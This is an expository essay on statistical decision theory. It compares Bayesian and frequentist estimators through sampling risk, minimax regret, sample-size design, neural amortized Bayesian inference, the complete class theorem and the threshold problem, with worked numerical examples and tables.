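The weights are easy to miss in a simulation study. If a study averages sampling risk evenly over values of θ from −2 to 2, X/2 has an average risk of about 0.58 and X has an average risk of 1. If the range is −5 to 5 instead, the average for X/2 rises to about 2.33 and the average for X is still 1. Such a study may be described as using no prior, but its ranking depends on a uniform one. A minimax comparison avoids choosing a range by giving all the weight to the worst value of θ, which favours X because the risk of the other two procedures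 has no upper limit. Only dominance needs no weights, and none of these three procedures dominates another.

Bayarri and Berger note that in practice people use a procedure on a series of different problems, each with its own θ, so its long-run record is an average over both the data and the parameter. They attribute this view to Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of frequentist statistics, and argue that textbooks describe repeated sampling with θ fixed for mathematical convenience. If a procedure has the same sampling risk at every θ, that is also its average risk over any series of problems.

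Bayarri and Berger give the example of an interval for an unknown success probability based on 50 trials. With a loss of 1 when the interval misses the true value and 0 otherwise, its sampling risk is the probability of a miss. The interval is designed to miss 5% of the time. The actual rate varies with the true probability, from zero at the extremes to 11.6% at 0.049 and 0.951, so the worst-case coverage is 88.4%. But when they average over neighbouring values of the true probability, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, coverage is close to 95% everywhere. This averaging assumes only that the true probability varies a little from one problem to the next.

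Some decision makers cannot defend even a rough prior. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, recommends that they compare procedures by maximum regret. A procedure's regret at a given θ is the gap between the best result possible at that θ and the procedure's average result over samples. For a choice between two treatments, regret equals the probability of choosing the worse treatment times the harm from choosing it.

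Suppose the standard treatment cures half of all patients, and a clinic will adopt a new one if it cures at least six of ten trial patients. If the new treatment really cures 60%, the clinic fails to adopt it with probability 0.37, and the regret is 0.1 × 0.37 = 0.037. If it cures 40%, the clinic adopts it with probability 0.17, and the regret is 0.017. The regret never exceeds 0.04, whatever share of patients the new treatment cures. If the clinic always kept the standard treatment, the regret could reach 0.5.

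A clinic that cared only about the worst possible cure rate would keep the standard treatment whatever the trial showed, because doing so guarantees a cure rate of one half. Any rule that sometimes adopts the new treatment does worse than that if the new treatment is slightly inferior. Manski prefers regret partly for this reason. Under squared error, maximum risk and maximum regret are the same, because the best possible loss is zero at every θ.

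The Bayesian reply still partly applies to maximum regret. Manski notes that the econometrician Jörg Stoye proved a result about treatment choice by showing that the minimax-regret rule also maximises expected welfare under a particular worst-case prior. At least in that problem, then, the criterion has its own weights, which come from the structure of the problem rather than from anyone's beliefs. This is an advantage for a public body whose members hold different beliefs, but less of one for a workshop that knows its pieces are usually close to nominal.

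### Choosing before the data arrive

Some decisions must be made before the data arrive. A laboratory must choose the size of an experiment before running it, and a medical regulator may want the rule for interpreting a trial written down before the trial begins. Manski adds that researchers and decision makers are often different people. A health planner may see only a published estimate, and then needs a rule that turns such estimates into decisions and works well across the samples the researchers might have drawn. In these situations, sampling risk averages over data that are still uncertain.

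Berger's objection that such averaging is bizarre applies to decisions made after seeing the data. Once the balance reads 2, how a procedure would perform on a reading of −3 seems irrelevant, and averaging over readings treats a known quantity as unknown.

Berger agrees with Manski about the design of experiments, so Manski's point about design does not answer this objection. A second reply is that conditioning on the data yields a decision only for someone with a credible prior. Bayesians have long struggled to say where priors should come from, and Manski cites the wide range of views among statisticians who discussed Bayesian analysis of clinical trials. There are several default priors, and they can lead to different decisions, so they do not solve this problem.

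The second reply answers Berger but only partly supports sampling risk. A statistician who cannot settle on one credible prior may still have a credible range of priors. Suppose everyone in the workshop agrees on a normal prior with variance 1 and a centre somewhere between −1 and 1. At a reading of 2, the posterior mean then lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Under every one of these priors, an estimate of 1 is at least as close to the posterior mean as an estimate of 2, so posterior risk favours 1 without anyone picking a prior. If the centres ranged from −4 to 4, the priors would disagree, and posterior risk would not rank the two estimates.

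*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) describes evaluating procedures in advance as controversial when the decision maker does not need to commit in advance. Berger has the better case for someone who has observed the data and trusts their prior. But for someone who must publish a rule, or persuade readers with other priors, an average over possible data is often the only criterion that everyone involved can accept.

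### How many observations to collect

In the sample-size example from Bayarri and Berger, the data are counts that follow a Poisson distribution, whose mean and variance both equal θ. The estimator is the average of n counts, and the loss is squared error divided by √θ. The average has no bias and a variance of θ/n, so its sampling risk is

(θ/n)/√θ = √θ/n.

Suppose the statistician wants a risk of at most 0.1. The required sample size is then 10√θ, which depends on the unknown θ.

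One common recommendation is to use a best guess for θ, and another is to use an upper bound. Bayarri and Berger call the first needlessly dogmatic and the second needlessly conservative. Their own method uses the prior average of √θ instead. Suppose that θ is 4 with probability 0.6, 25 with probability 0.3 and 100 with probability 0.1. The average of √θ is

0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.7,

so 37 observations are enough. Using the most probable value, 4, would give 20 observations, and using the upper bound, 100, would give 100.

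| Sample size | Risk if θ = 4 | Risk if θ = 25 | Risk if θ = 100 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.185 |
| 37 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.037 |

Bayarri and Berger describe their method as a compromise between the best guess and the upper bound, which is true here but depends on the guess. If the statistician's best guess were the prior mean, 19.9, it would lead to 45 observations, more than the 37 that the average requires. The square root grows more slowly at higher values, so the average of √θ is never above the square root of the average θ. A sample of 37 also misses the target by a wide margin if θ is 100. A laboratory that would suffer badly in that case should give it more weight or set a separate limit on its risk.

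The estimator in this example is classical. The laboratory uses the prior only to help choose n, so it never has to compute a posterior. Bayesians often call such planning preposterior analysis.

Bayarri and Berger complain that textbooks on design concentrate on problems in which the answer does not depend on θ. In the workshop, for instance, the average of n readings has sampling risk 1/n whatever the true deviation is, so a prior would change nothing. Hypothesis tests are a common exception. Researchers usually choose a sample size that gives a test a good chance of detecting an effect of one specified size, whereas Bayarri and Berger would average that chance over a prior for the effect size.

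### Estimating sampling risk by simulation

A posterior can also be unavailable for practical reasons. Its denominator, m(x), rarely has a formula in large models, so statisticians often use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which generates a long sequence of parameter values whose distribution approaches the posterior. But MCMC can be slow, and it must start again for each new data set. Some scientific models are even harder to work with because they are programs that generate artificial data without giving a formula for f(x | θ).

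Sampling risk at a fixed θ needs only the ability to generate data:

1. Choose a value of θ.
2. Simulate a data set from the sampling model at that value.
3. Apply the procedure to it and record the loss.
4. Repeat the second and third steps B times and average the losses.

The error in this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√B. For the estimator X, the squared error has mean 1 and variance 2, so 5,000 simulated readings estimate the risk with a standard error of √(2/5,000), or 0.02. Repeating the calculation at other values of θ gives the risk function.

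The simulation also produces the full distribution of losses. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) points out that Wald's use of the mean loss was a choice, which almost all later work followed. At θ = √3, X and X/2 both have a sampling risk of 1. The median loss is about 0.45 for X and 0.75 for X/2, but the loss exceeds 4 about 4.6% of the time for X and 1.2% of the time for X/2. Someone who fears large errors may therefore prefer X/2 here.

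Manski applies the method to treatment choice when the data come from patients whose doctors chose their treatment, rather than from a randomised trial. The data do not show how patients would have fared on the other treatment. Each of the two treatments therefore has two unknown success rates, the rate among patients who received it and the rate it would have had among those who did not. A program by Manski and Valentyn Litvin tries 25 values for each of the four rates, or 390,625 combinations, and estimates regret from 5,000 simulated samples per combination.

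One rule picks whichever of treatments a and b has the higher observed success rate. When 90% of patients received the same treatment, its maximum regret is 0.90 at every sample size from 25 to 100. Another rule picks b if more than half of the patients either succeeded on b or failed on a. Its maximum regret is lower but rises from about 0.35 with 25 patients to 0.40 with 100. Manski's partial explanation is that chance affects the choice more in small samples, and a partly random choice limits the worst case. Theory that assumes very large samples would not have revealed this pattern.

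Simulating sampling risk takes little computation only if the procedure does. To find the sampling risk of a posterior mean computed by MCMC, the statistician must run MCMC on every simulated data set, because the procedure needs a posterior even though the evaluation does not. With 5,000 data sets at each of 100 values of θ, that means half a million runs.

Finding the best procedure is harder still. Manski describes it as three nested calculations. The innermost averages over data for one procedure and one θ, the next averages over θ or finds the worst case, and the outermost searches over all procedures. In 2019 he wrote that simulation could handle the innermost calculation, but he did not expect a practical general method for all three soon. When the middle calculation averages over a prior, researchers now use neural networks to approximate all three at once.

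### Training a network to approximate the Bayes rule

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A neural Bayes estimator is a network that takes a data set and returns an estimate. To train one, a researcher draws many parameter values θ₁, …, θ_B from the prior and simulates a data set x_b from the model at each θ_b. An algorithm then adjusts the weights w to reduce the average loss

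(1/B) Σ L(θ_b, δ_w(x_b)).

*Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) explains the reasoning behind this method. As B grows, the average approaches integrated risk. Integrated risk is also posterior risk averaged over the data, so the function that minimises it is the Bayes rule. If the network is flexible enough and training finds the best weights, the network gives the Bayes rule without computing a posterior.

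The workshop offers a miniature version. Let the "network" be cX, with the single weight c, and let the prior for θ have mean 0 and variance 1. For simulated pairs (θ_b, x_b), the value of c that minimises average squared error is

c = Σ θ_b x_b / Σ x_b².

As the number of pairs grows, the average of θX approaches 1 and the average of X² approaches 2, so c approaches 1/2, which gives the Bayes rule X/2. The calculation used neither Bayes' theorem nor the formula for the normal density. It works because, among simulated pairs with readings close to 2, the values of θ are in effect draws from the posterior for that reading, and their mean minimises squared error within that group.

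A network can also learn a whole posterior distribution. It outputs a density q(θ | x) and is trained with the loss −log q(θ | x), which is large when q assigns low density to the true parameter. At each x, the posterior average of this loss is smallest when q is the posterior itself. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher and colleagues, 2025) shows that averaging the loss over simulated pairs (θ, x) removes the need to evaluate the true posterior or draw from it. Researchers call this approach amortised inference because most of the computation happens once, during training, and each later data set takes very little time.

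The prior remains essential because it determines which parameter values appear in training. If the researcher drew deviations from a normal distribution centred at 4, the same method would learn (X + 4)/2 instead of X/2. A user who disagrees with the prior generally has to train another network.

### How close trained networks come

The approximation can be excellent on simple problems. In *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024) trained a network on the workshop's problem, with a standard normal prior and between 10 and 100 readings of variance 1. After about 1.3 million simulated data sets, the network's posterior means matched those from the exact formula almost perfectly.

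They also tested a model of quick two-way decisions, in which evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries. They used 500 simulated data sets of 200 decisions each to compare a network against MCMC and EZ diffusion, a non-Bayesian method that calculates three parameters from three summary statistics. The table gives the root mean squared error for each parameter.

| Parameter | EZ diffusion | Network | MCMC |
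|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of evidence gathering | 0.136 | 0.113 | 0.115 |
| Distance between boundaries | 0.128 | 0.076 | 0.081 |
| Time spent on other processes | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The network was as accurate as MCMC in a comparison that excludes 29 data sets on which MCMC failed to converge. The network returned results for all 500. Its lead over EZ diffusion is less informative because Wu and colleagues drew the true parameters from the same prior that the network and MCMC used. The test therefore estimates integrated risk under that prior, and no method can beat the exact Bayes rule on it, just as no estimate can beat the Bayes rule on posterior risk under a borrowed prior.

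Harder problems produced larger errors. Shreshtth and colleagues estimated 20 regression coefficients from 10 to 30 observations. They compared two network designs, Deep Sets and Set Transformer, with ridge regression, which analyses each data set separately and shrinks its coefficients toward zero. In each experiment, the true coefficients were one of K fixed vectors, which the networks had to learn from training examples. The errors below are total squared errors over the 20 coefficients, averaged over 200 test data sets.

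| Number of possible vectors | Ridge | Deep Sets | Set Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.027 | 0.248 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 5.245 | 1.031 | 0.102 |
| 50 | 4.822 | 6.242 | 2.370 |

With 5 possible vectors, Deep Sets and Set Transformer were both far more accurate than ridge regression. With 50, Deep Sets was less accurate than ridge, so the paper's summary that the networks' errors were one to two orders of magnitude below ridge's does not hold in that case. Also with 50, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 31.5% of the time for Deep Sets and 62.3% for Set Transformer.

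The networks were not close to the Bayes rule there either. Anyone who knew the 50 vectors could compare each with the data, and ten observations would almost always identify the right one, so the exact Bayes rule would have an error close to zero. The networks did worse because they had not learned the prior well enough, although the posterior is easy to calculate once the vectors are known.

Another of their experiments had 100 coefficients, many of them zero. The lasso, a non-Bayesian method that sets small coefficients to zero, recovered the direction of the coefficient vector almost perfectly. The network approached this accuracy only after long training, but it was faster on new data sets.

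Mittal and colleagues found that the choice of training loss can greatly affect squared prediction error. They compared networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses gradients. In a regression with 100 inputs, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had an error of 18.7, and a transformer trained with the −log q loss had an error of 43.3. A similar network trained with reverse KL, a different measure of distance from the posterior, had an error of 29.4. In a nonlinear regression with one input, the errors were 0.37 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 16.1 for the −log q loss and 0.39 for reverse KL.

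The failure on nonlinear regression probably occurs because very different parameter values can produce the same predictions, so the posterior has many separate peaks. A network that spreads its density over all of them also covers the poor values in between. The −log q loss rewards a network for giving probability to the true parameters, not for predicting well. The reverse-KL method does better here, but it has to evaluate the prior and the likelihood, so it does not suit a model that can only generate data.

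### What the training average can hide

The training loss is an average over the prior, so errors in rare cases barely affect it. Suppose a network for the workshop correctly halves readings up to 3 but returns 1.5 for anything higher. Its integrated risk is 0.502, compared with 0.500 for the exact Bayes rule. But at a reading of 6 it returns 1.5 instead of 3, which raises the posterior risk from 0.5 to 2.75. Only about one in 100,000 simulated readings exceeds 6, so more training of the same kind would do little to correct this.

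A network can also fail on one parameter while doing well on the rest. Suppose it estimates 64 means from ten observations each, with standard normal priors and noise of variance 1. The Bayes rule has a risk of 1/11, or 0.091, for each mean. If the network matches the Bayes rule on 63 means but always returns zero for the other, its risk for that mean is 1, eleven times as high. Its average risk over all 64 means is still only 0.105.

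Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision*, found failures of this kind in practice. One part of their networks summarises the data, and the other turns the summary into a posterior. If the summary contains nothing about some parameter early in training, the second part returns the prior for that parameter and ignores the corresponding part of the summary. The first part then gets almost no signal to improve the summary there, so training can stall. In two test problems, one with 64 normal means and one with 32 parameters of uniform distributions, the gap remained even with 100,000 simulated data sets.

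A common check on interval coverage can miss this failure. Parameters drawn from the prior fall inside the prior's 95% interval 95% of the time, so a network that ignores the data and returns the prior passes the check. Olischläger and colleagues instead measure how closely the summary tracks the worst-recovered combination of parameters, on a scale from 0 to 1. For simulated images of gravitational lenses, with 17 parameters, this measure was 0.61 for one type of network and 0.73 for another. It rose to at least 0.87 with an added loss that pushes the summary toward the posterior means. The added loss gave no consistent improvement in a model of how mice exchange gut bacteria, where poor training did not seem to cause the errors.

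Sampling risk offers another check on a trained network, which runs fast enough that a researcher can simulate thousands of data sets at each of many fixed values of θ and look for places where the risk is high. In the workshop, the faulty network has a sampling risk of about 20 at θ = 6, compared with 9.25 for the Bayes rule X/2 and 1 for X. The check reveals both the network's error and the weakness of the Bayes rule at values that are unlikely under the prior.

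Such a check covers only data that the simulator can produce. Wu and colleagues added a single stray reading to typical data. With ten normal readings and a stray one of 100, the exact posterior mean moves by about 100/12, or 8.3, and the network's estimate moved by the same amount. The network had reproduced the Bayes rule, including its sensitivity to outliers. In the decision model, one extreme response time severely distorted the estimates, and several very short ones produced negative estimates for a duration.

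Wu and colleagues then trained networks on data in which each observation had a 10% chance of coming from a distribution with much heavier tails. When estimating the normal mean, the network trained with the heaviest tails almost ignored extreme observations. The heavier tails changed the sampling model used in training, and therefore the Bayes rule that the network was learning to approximate.

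## When does a Bayesian estimator beat a non-Bayesian one under sampling risk?

A Bayesian estimator usually has lower sampling risk than a non-Bayesian one when the true parameter value is close enough to the prior guess, and higher sampling risk when it is farther away. How close it must be depends on how much weight the estimator gives to the data. For simple problems, an exact formula gives the maximum distance, but it is hard to use in practice because it contains the unknown parameter.

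### Estimating a proportion from sixteen pieces

Suppose the workshop inspects 16 pieces from a large batch and finds scratches on X of them. The parameter θ is now the proportion of scratched pieces in the batch, so X has a binomial distribution. The usual non-Bayesian estimator is the sample proportion, X/16. It is unbiased, so its sampling risk under squared-error loss is its variance, θ(1 − θ)/16.

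A Bayesian might use a beta prior, whose density is proportional to θ^(α − 1)(1 − θ)^(β − 1). The posterior mean is then (X + α)/(16 + α + β), which is the proportion we would get by adding α scratched pieces and β sound ones to the sample. With α = β = 2, the estimator is (X + 2)/20. Its variance is 16θ(1 − θ)/400 and its bias is (2 − 4θ)/20, so its sampling risk is

[16θ(1 − θ) + (2 − 4θ)²]/400 = 4/400 = 0.01.

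The terms in θ cancel, so the risk is the same for every batch. X/16 has a higher risk than this when θ is between 0.2 and 0.8, where θ(1 − θ) exceeds 0.16. The table also includes (X + 1)/18, the Bayes rule for a uniform prior (α = β = 1).

| | X/16 | (X + 1)/18 | (X + 2)/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling risk at θ = 0 | 0 | 0.0031 | 0.0100 |
| Sampling risk at θ = 0.1 | 0.0056 | 0.0064 | 0.0100 |
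| Sampling risk at θ = 0.2 | 0.0100 | 0.0090 | 0.0100 |
| Sampling risk at θ = 0.5 | 0.0156 | 0.0123 | 0.0100 |
| Worst case | 0.0156 | 0.0123 | 0.0100 |
| Average under a uniform prior | 0.0104 | 0.0093 | 0.0100 |

None of the three estimators dominates another. (X + 2)/20 has the lowest worst-case risk, and (X + 1)/18 has the lowest average risk under a uniform prior because it is the Bayes rule for that prior. X/16 has the highest risk of the three on both measures, but the lowest for a batch with very few scratched pieces.

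The estimator (X + 2)/20 is minimax among all procedures because, as the lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* explain, it is a Bayes rule with constant risk. Its worst-case risk therefore equals the lowest possible integrated risk under the beta prior, and no procedure's worst-case risk can be below that.

### What each way of ranking assumes

Dominance requires only a sampling model and a loss function, but here it doesn't determine which estimator to choose. The other rankings need further assumptions and can be quite sensitive to them.

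A procedure can have the lowest worst-case risk and still do worse than another at most values of θ. For n pieces, the minimax estimator is the posterior mean under a beta prior with α = β = √n/2. With 10,000 pieces, its constant risk is about 2% below the worst-case risk of the sample proportion, but its risk is higher than the sample proportion's whenever θ lies outside the range from 0.43 to 0.57. At θ = 0.1 its risk is 2.7 times as high, so a workshop that scratches about one piece in ten would gain nothing from the lower worst-case risk.

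The worst case also depends on the loss. Martínez, Khare and Elzo (2015), in *On the Bayesness, minimaxity and admissibility of point estimators of allelic frequencies*, estimate the frequency θ of a gene variant in a population. For eight animals, which carry 16 copies of the gene, their minimax estimator under squared error is (X + 2)/20, where X is the number of copies that are the variant. They also consider squared error divided by θ(1 − θ), which penalises a given error more when the variant is very rare or very common. Under this loss, X/16 has a constant risk of 1/16 and is both minimax and the Bayes rule for a uniform prior. The risk of (X + 2)/20 now grows without limit as θ approaches 0 or 1.

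The prior determines which estimator has the lower integrated risk, and two common default priors rank X/16 and (X + 2)/20 differently. The integrated risk of (X + 2)/20 is 0.01 under every prior, so X/16 does better whenever θ(1 − θ) averages less than 0.16. Under the uniform prior, θ(1 − θ) averages 0.167, so X/16 does slightly worse. Under a beta prior with α = β = 1/2, which Bayarri and Berger call the customary choice for an objective Bayesian, it averages 0.125, so X/16 does better, with an integrated risk of 0.0078.

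Bayarri and Berger also discuss gamma-minimax, which replaces the single prior with a class of priors. In its usual form, it selects the procedure with the smallest maximum integrated risk over the class. Suppose the workshop will say only that θ averages at most 0.1 across batches. Under any such prior, θ(1 − θ) averages at most 0.09, so X/16 has an integrated risk of at most 0.0056 and beats (X + 2)/20. Restricted risk Bayes, with a uniform prior and a limit of 0.0125 on sampling risk, rules out X/16 and selects (X + 1)/18.

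The statistician Leonard Savage proposed maximum regret in 1951 as a less conservative alternative to minimax, but under squared error the two give the same ranking.

*Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* regards eliminating dominated procedures as uncontroversial and finds no consensus on how to choose among the rest. It proposes comparing whole distributions of loss. One procedure is better than another if its loss is at least as likely to be below the cutoff for every θ and every cutoff, and more likely for some θ and cutoff. At θ = 0.5, the error of (X + 2)/20 is four-fifths that of X/16 in every sample. But at θ = 0, X/16 is exactly right and (X + 2)/20 is always off by 0.1, so this comparison doesn't rank them either.

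It could not have done so, because a procedure that is better in this sense also has a mean loss at least as low at every θ. The stricter standard can also fail to rank two estimators that sampling risk does rank. The James–Stein estimator has a lower average loss than the unadjusted readings, but in simulations with three true means of zero it produced losses above about 12 more often.

### What the complete class theorem says

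Some Bayesians argue that the search for a good non-Bayesian procedure is pointless because every procedure worth using is Bayesian. They base this on the complete class theorem, which goes back to Wald. A class of procedures is complete if every procedure outside it is dominated by one inside it.

The theorem is easiest to see with two parameter values. In an example from *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, urn 1 contains 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and urn 2 contains 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. A statistician sees one ball and guesses which urn it came from. The loss from a wrong guess is 10 if the ball came from urn 1 and 6 if it came from urn 2. There are eight ways to assign a guess to each colour, and four of them are admissible.

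| Guess urn 1 after seeing | Risk if urn 1 | Risk if urn 2 | Bayes rule when the prior probability of urn 1 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No colour | 10 | 0 | below 0.146 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 0.146 to 0.545 |
| Blue or green | 1 | 3.6 | 0.545 to 0.706 |
| Any colour | 0 | 6 | above 0.706 |

Each admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some range of priors. We can show this by plotting every rule as a point, with its risk under urn 1 on one axis and its risk under urn 2 on the other. If the statistician may choose between rules at random, any point on the line between two rules is also attainable, so the attainable points form a convex polygon. Admissible rules lie on the polygon's lower-left edge. Through any point on that edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the polygon without cutting through it. The line's slope gives the ratio of the two prior probabilities, and no attainable rule has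 a lower average risk under that prior.

The same argument works for any finite number of parameter values if randomisation is possible and the set of attainable risks contains its lower boundary. With infinitely many parameter values, the theorem needs more conditions and usually has to include limits of Bayes rules. In one standard version, every admissible estimator is a limit of Bayes rules under proper priors if every data set has positive density at every θ and the loss is continuous, strictly convex in the estimate and unbounded as the estimate goes to infinity.

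Unbiased estimators usually arise as limits of Bayes rules. For one reading X with mean θ and variance 1, the Bayes rule under a normal prior centred at zero with variance τ² is τ²X/(1 + τ²), which approaches X as τ² grows. But X is not a Bayes rule under any proper prior with finite variance. If an estimator δ is both unbiased and a posterior mean, conditioning on θ first shows that the average of θδ equals the average of θ², and conditioning on the data first shows that it equals the average of δ². Expanding the square then shows that (δ − θ)² averages zero. *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation* (2015) calls this a well-known fact. An estimator can therefore have both properties only if it equals θ with probability 1 when θ is drawn from the prior.

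*The Bayesian Way* (2025) says that every admissible estimator corresponds to a Bayes estimator under some prior, possibly improper, and treats this as a compelling reason for frequentists to accept Bayesian procedures. A forum post, *Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive? (Part two)*, goes further and says that under weak conditions the admissible rules are precisely those that minimise posterior expected loss. The converse does not always hold, because some Bayes rules are inadmissible. For example, a prior for the proportion θ of scratched pieces might put probability 1/2 on θ = 0 and 1/2 on θ = 1. In a sample of sixteen pieces, counts from 1 to 15 then have probability zero, so a rule that reports 0 when no pieces are scratched, 1 when all sixteen are, and the impossible value 5 otherwise is a Bayes rule. A rule that reports 1 instead of 5 dominates it. When a parameter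 has finitely many possible values, a Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives every one of them positive probability.

Even where the theorem holds, it only guarantees that each admissible procedure matches some prior, which need not express anyone's beliefs. For example, the minimax estimator of a proportion uses a beta prior with α = β = 2 for 16 pieces and α = β = 50 for 10,000, but an opinion about the proportion of scratched pieces in a batch should not depend on how many the workshop plans to inspect.

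The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a particular prior will perform well. In the urn problem, always guessing urn 2 is admissible, but it is the worst of the four admissible rules if the ball came from urn 1. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* gives a more serious example, which it credits to Ritov and Wasserman. Suppose there are ten billion combinations of production settings, each with its own scratch rate, and the goal is to estimate the average rate. The workshop inspects 10,000 pieces from combinations chosen at random. The inspector records each result with a known probability, which varies between combinations but is never below 0.1.

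A Bayesian who gives every scratch rate an independent uniform prior learns nothing about the combinations that the sample missed, which is nearly all of them. The posterior mean of the average rate therefore stays within a millionth of 0.5. If the true average is 0.2, the squared error is 0.09. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which is not Bayesian, divides each recorded scratch by its recording probability, adds up the results, and divides by 10,000. It has no bias, and its variance is at most 0.001. It is inadmissible, because it can exceed 1 and capping it at 1 would reduce its error. In this problem an inadmissible estimator easily beats an admissible Bayes rule, unless the true average is close to 0.5.

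A Bayesian can reply that independent priors are a poor choice here. *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) considers a similar reply for the problem of estimating the integral of a squared function, where the posterior mean has too much error and a frequentist correction removes the bias. A Bayesian could look for a prior that reproduces the correction, but the paper objects that such a prior would depend on the quantity being estimated and would reflect acceptance of the frequentist analysis rather than prior uncertainty. I think this objection is fair as far as the theorem is concerned. If we choose a prior because its estimator has low sampling risk, then sampling risk justifies the estimator and the prior adds no support.

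### How good must the prior guess be?

Samaniego and Reneau (1994), in *Toward a Reconciliation of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches to Point Estimation*, ask which priors lead to an estimator that beats the best non-Bayesian one. Finding the boundary between those priors and the rest is what Samaniego calls the threshold problem. Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, present the simplest version, with a single true value θ.

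Let F be an unbiased estimator with variance σ². The Bayesian combines it with a prior guess θ₀:

B = aF + (1 − a)θ₀.

The number a, which is at least 0 and less than 1, is the weight on the data. The variance of B is a²σ² and its bias is (1 − a)(θ₀ − θ), so B has lower sampling risk than F when

a²σ² + (1 − a)²(θ₀ − θ)² < σ².

Move a²σ² to the right and divide both sides by (1 − a)²σ². Since 1 − a² = (1 − a)(1 + a), the condition becomes

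Δ < (1 + a)/(1 − a), where Δ = (θ₀ − θ)²/σ².

Δ is the squared error of the prior guess divided by the unbiased estimator's variance. With a = 0.8, the limit on Δ is 1.8/0.2 = 9, so the Bayesian estimator has lower sampling risk if the guess is less than three of the unbiased estimator's standard deviations from the truth. The table gives the limits for other weights, with risks as multiples of σ².

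| Weight on the data, a | Limit on Δ | Limit in standard deviations | Risk if the guess is exact | Risk if the guess is off by 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.73 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 3 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 4.36 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 14.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The earlier examples follow the same formula. Halving the balance reading has a = 0.5 and gives lower risk when the true value is within √3 of zero. The estimator (X + 2)/20 equals 0.8 times X/16 plus 0.2 times 0.5, so it has a = 0.8 and a prior guess of 0.5. At θ = 0.2, the guess is off by 0.3 and X/16 has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the two risk functions cross there because the guess is off by three standard deviations.

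The limit grows without bound as a approaches 1, so for any prior guess, however bad, some weight makes the Bayesian estimator better. Neath and Langenfeld call this truly surprising. It is less surprising given how small the improvement is when the guess is very bad. The Bayesian estimator then has lower risk only if it is almost the same as the non-Bayesian one. For a given Δ, the best weight is Δ/(1 + Δ), which reduces the risk by a fraction 1/(1 + Δ). The largest possible reduction is 10% if the guess is off by three standard deviations and about 1% if it is off by ten.

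If the weight comes from a normal prior with variance σ₀², then a = σ₀²/(σ² + σ₀²), and the condition simplifies to

(θ₀ − θ)² < σ² + 2σ₀².

With a more uncertain prior, the prior guess can therefore be further from θ and the Bayesian estimator can still beat F. The formula also shows that if the prior is exactly right, θ falls within the limit about 92% of the time when σ² = σ₀², as in the original weighing example, and about 84% of the time when the data are much more precise than the prior. In the remaining cases, the Bayesian estimator has higher sampling risk than F even though its prior is correct.

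The derivation does not require a to come from a prior. Neath and Langenfeld note that the comparison is also between an unbiased estimator and a shrinkage estimator, and a non-Bayesian could choose to shrink to reduce variance. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) points out that F is unbiased and B is biased when the parameter is fixed, but B is unbiased and F is biased when the data are fixed and we average over the posterior. The threshold is therefore a condition for when shrinking toward θ₀ lowers sampling risk, and a Bayesian with a flat prior, who reports F, counts as non-Bayesian in this comparison.

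### Averaging over a true prior

Samaniego and Reneau's original contest is slightly more general. It includes a "true prior", the actual distribution of θ, which neither statistician knows. The Bayesian uses an operational prior, which may be wrong. The winner is the estimator with the lower sampling risk averaged over the true prior. Their results cover exponential families, such as the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions, with conjugate priors, meaning priors that give posteriors of the same form.

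If the true prior has mean μ and variance V, the average squared error of the guess is V + (μ − θ₀)². Averaging both risks gives the condition

[V + (μ − θ₀)²]/σ² < (1 + a)/(1 − a),

where σ² is now also an average if the variance of F depends on θ. With V = 0, this reduces to the version with a single true value.

In the workshop, the limit for halving the reading is 3. If the pieces' deviations have mean 0 and variance 1, as the operational prior assumes, the left side is 1 and halving is better than leaving the reading unadjusted. If their mean is actually 1 and their variance is still 1, the left side is 2 and halving is still better, with an average risk of 0.75 against 1. A wrong operational prior can therefore still produce the better estimator. In the earlier case, where the deviations had mean 0 and variance 4, the left side is 4, so halving did worse.

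Samaniego and Reneau conclude that neither approach is always better and that the choice depends crucially on the quality of the prior information. Neath and Langenfeld's summary is more favourable to Bayesians. They say the Bayesian point estimator is better unless the statistician is both "misguided" (has a poor prior guess) and "stubborn" (puts too much weight on it).

### Ninety-nine students and a novel

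Samaniego (2010), in *A Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches to Estimation*, describes an experiment with 99 students. Each student gave a prior guess for the proportion of the 758 pages in an edition of Somerset Maugham's novel *Of Human Bondage* whose first word has six or more letters. Each also gave a weight for the data, which would come from a random sample of 10 pages. The non-Bayesian competitor was the sample proportion.

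The true proportion was 228/758, or 0.301, so the sample proportion had a standard deviation of about 0.145. By the threshold formula, 88 of the 99 students had an estimator with lower sampling risk than the sample proportion. For 66 of them, the prior guess was within one standard deviation of the truth, so the guess alone would have had lower risk, even without data. The other 22 also needed to weight the guess and the data sensibly.

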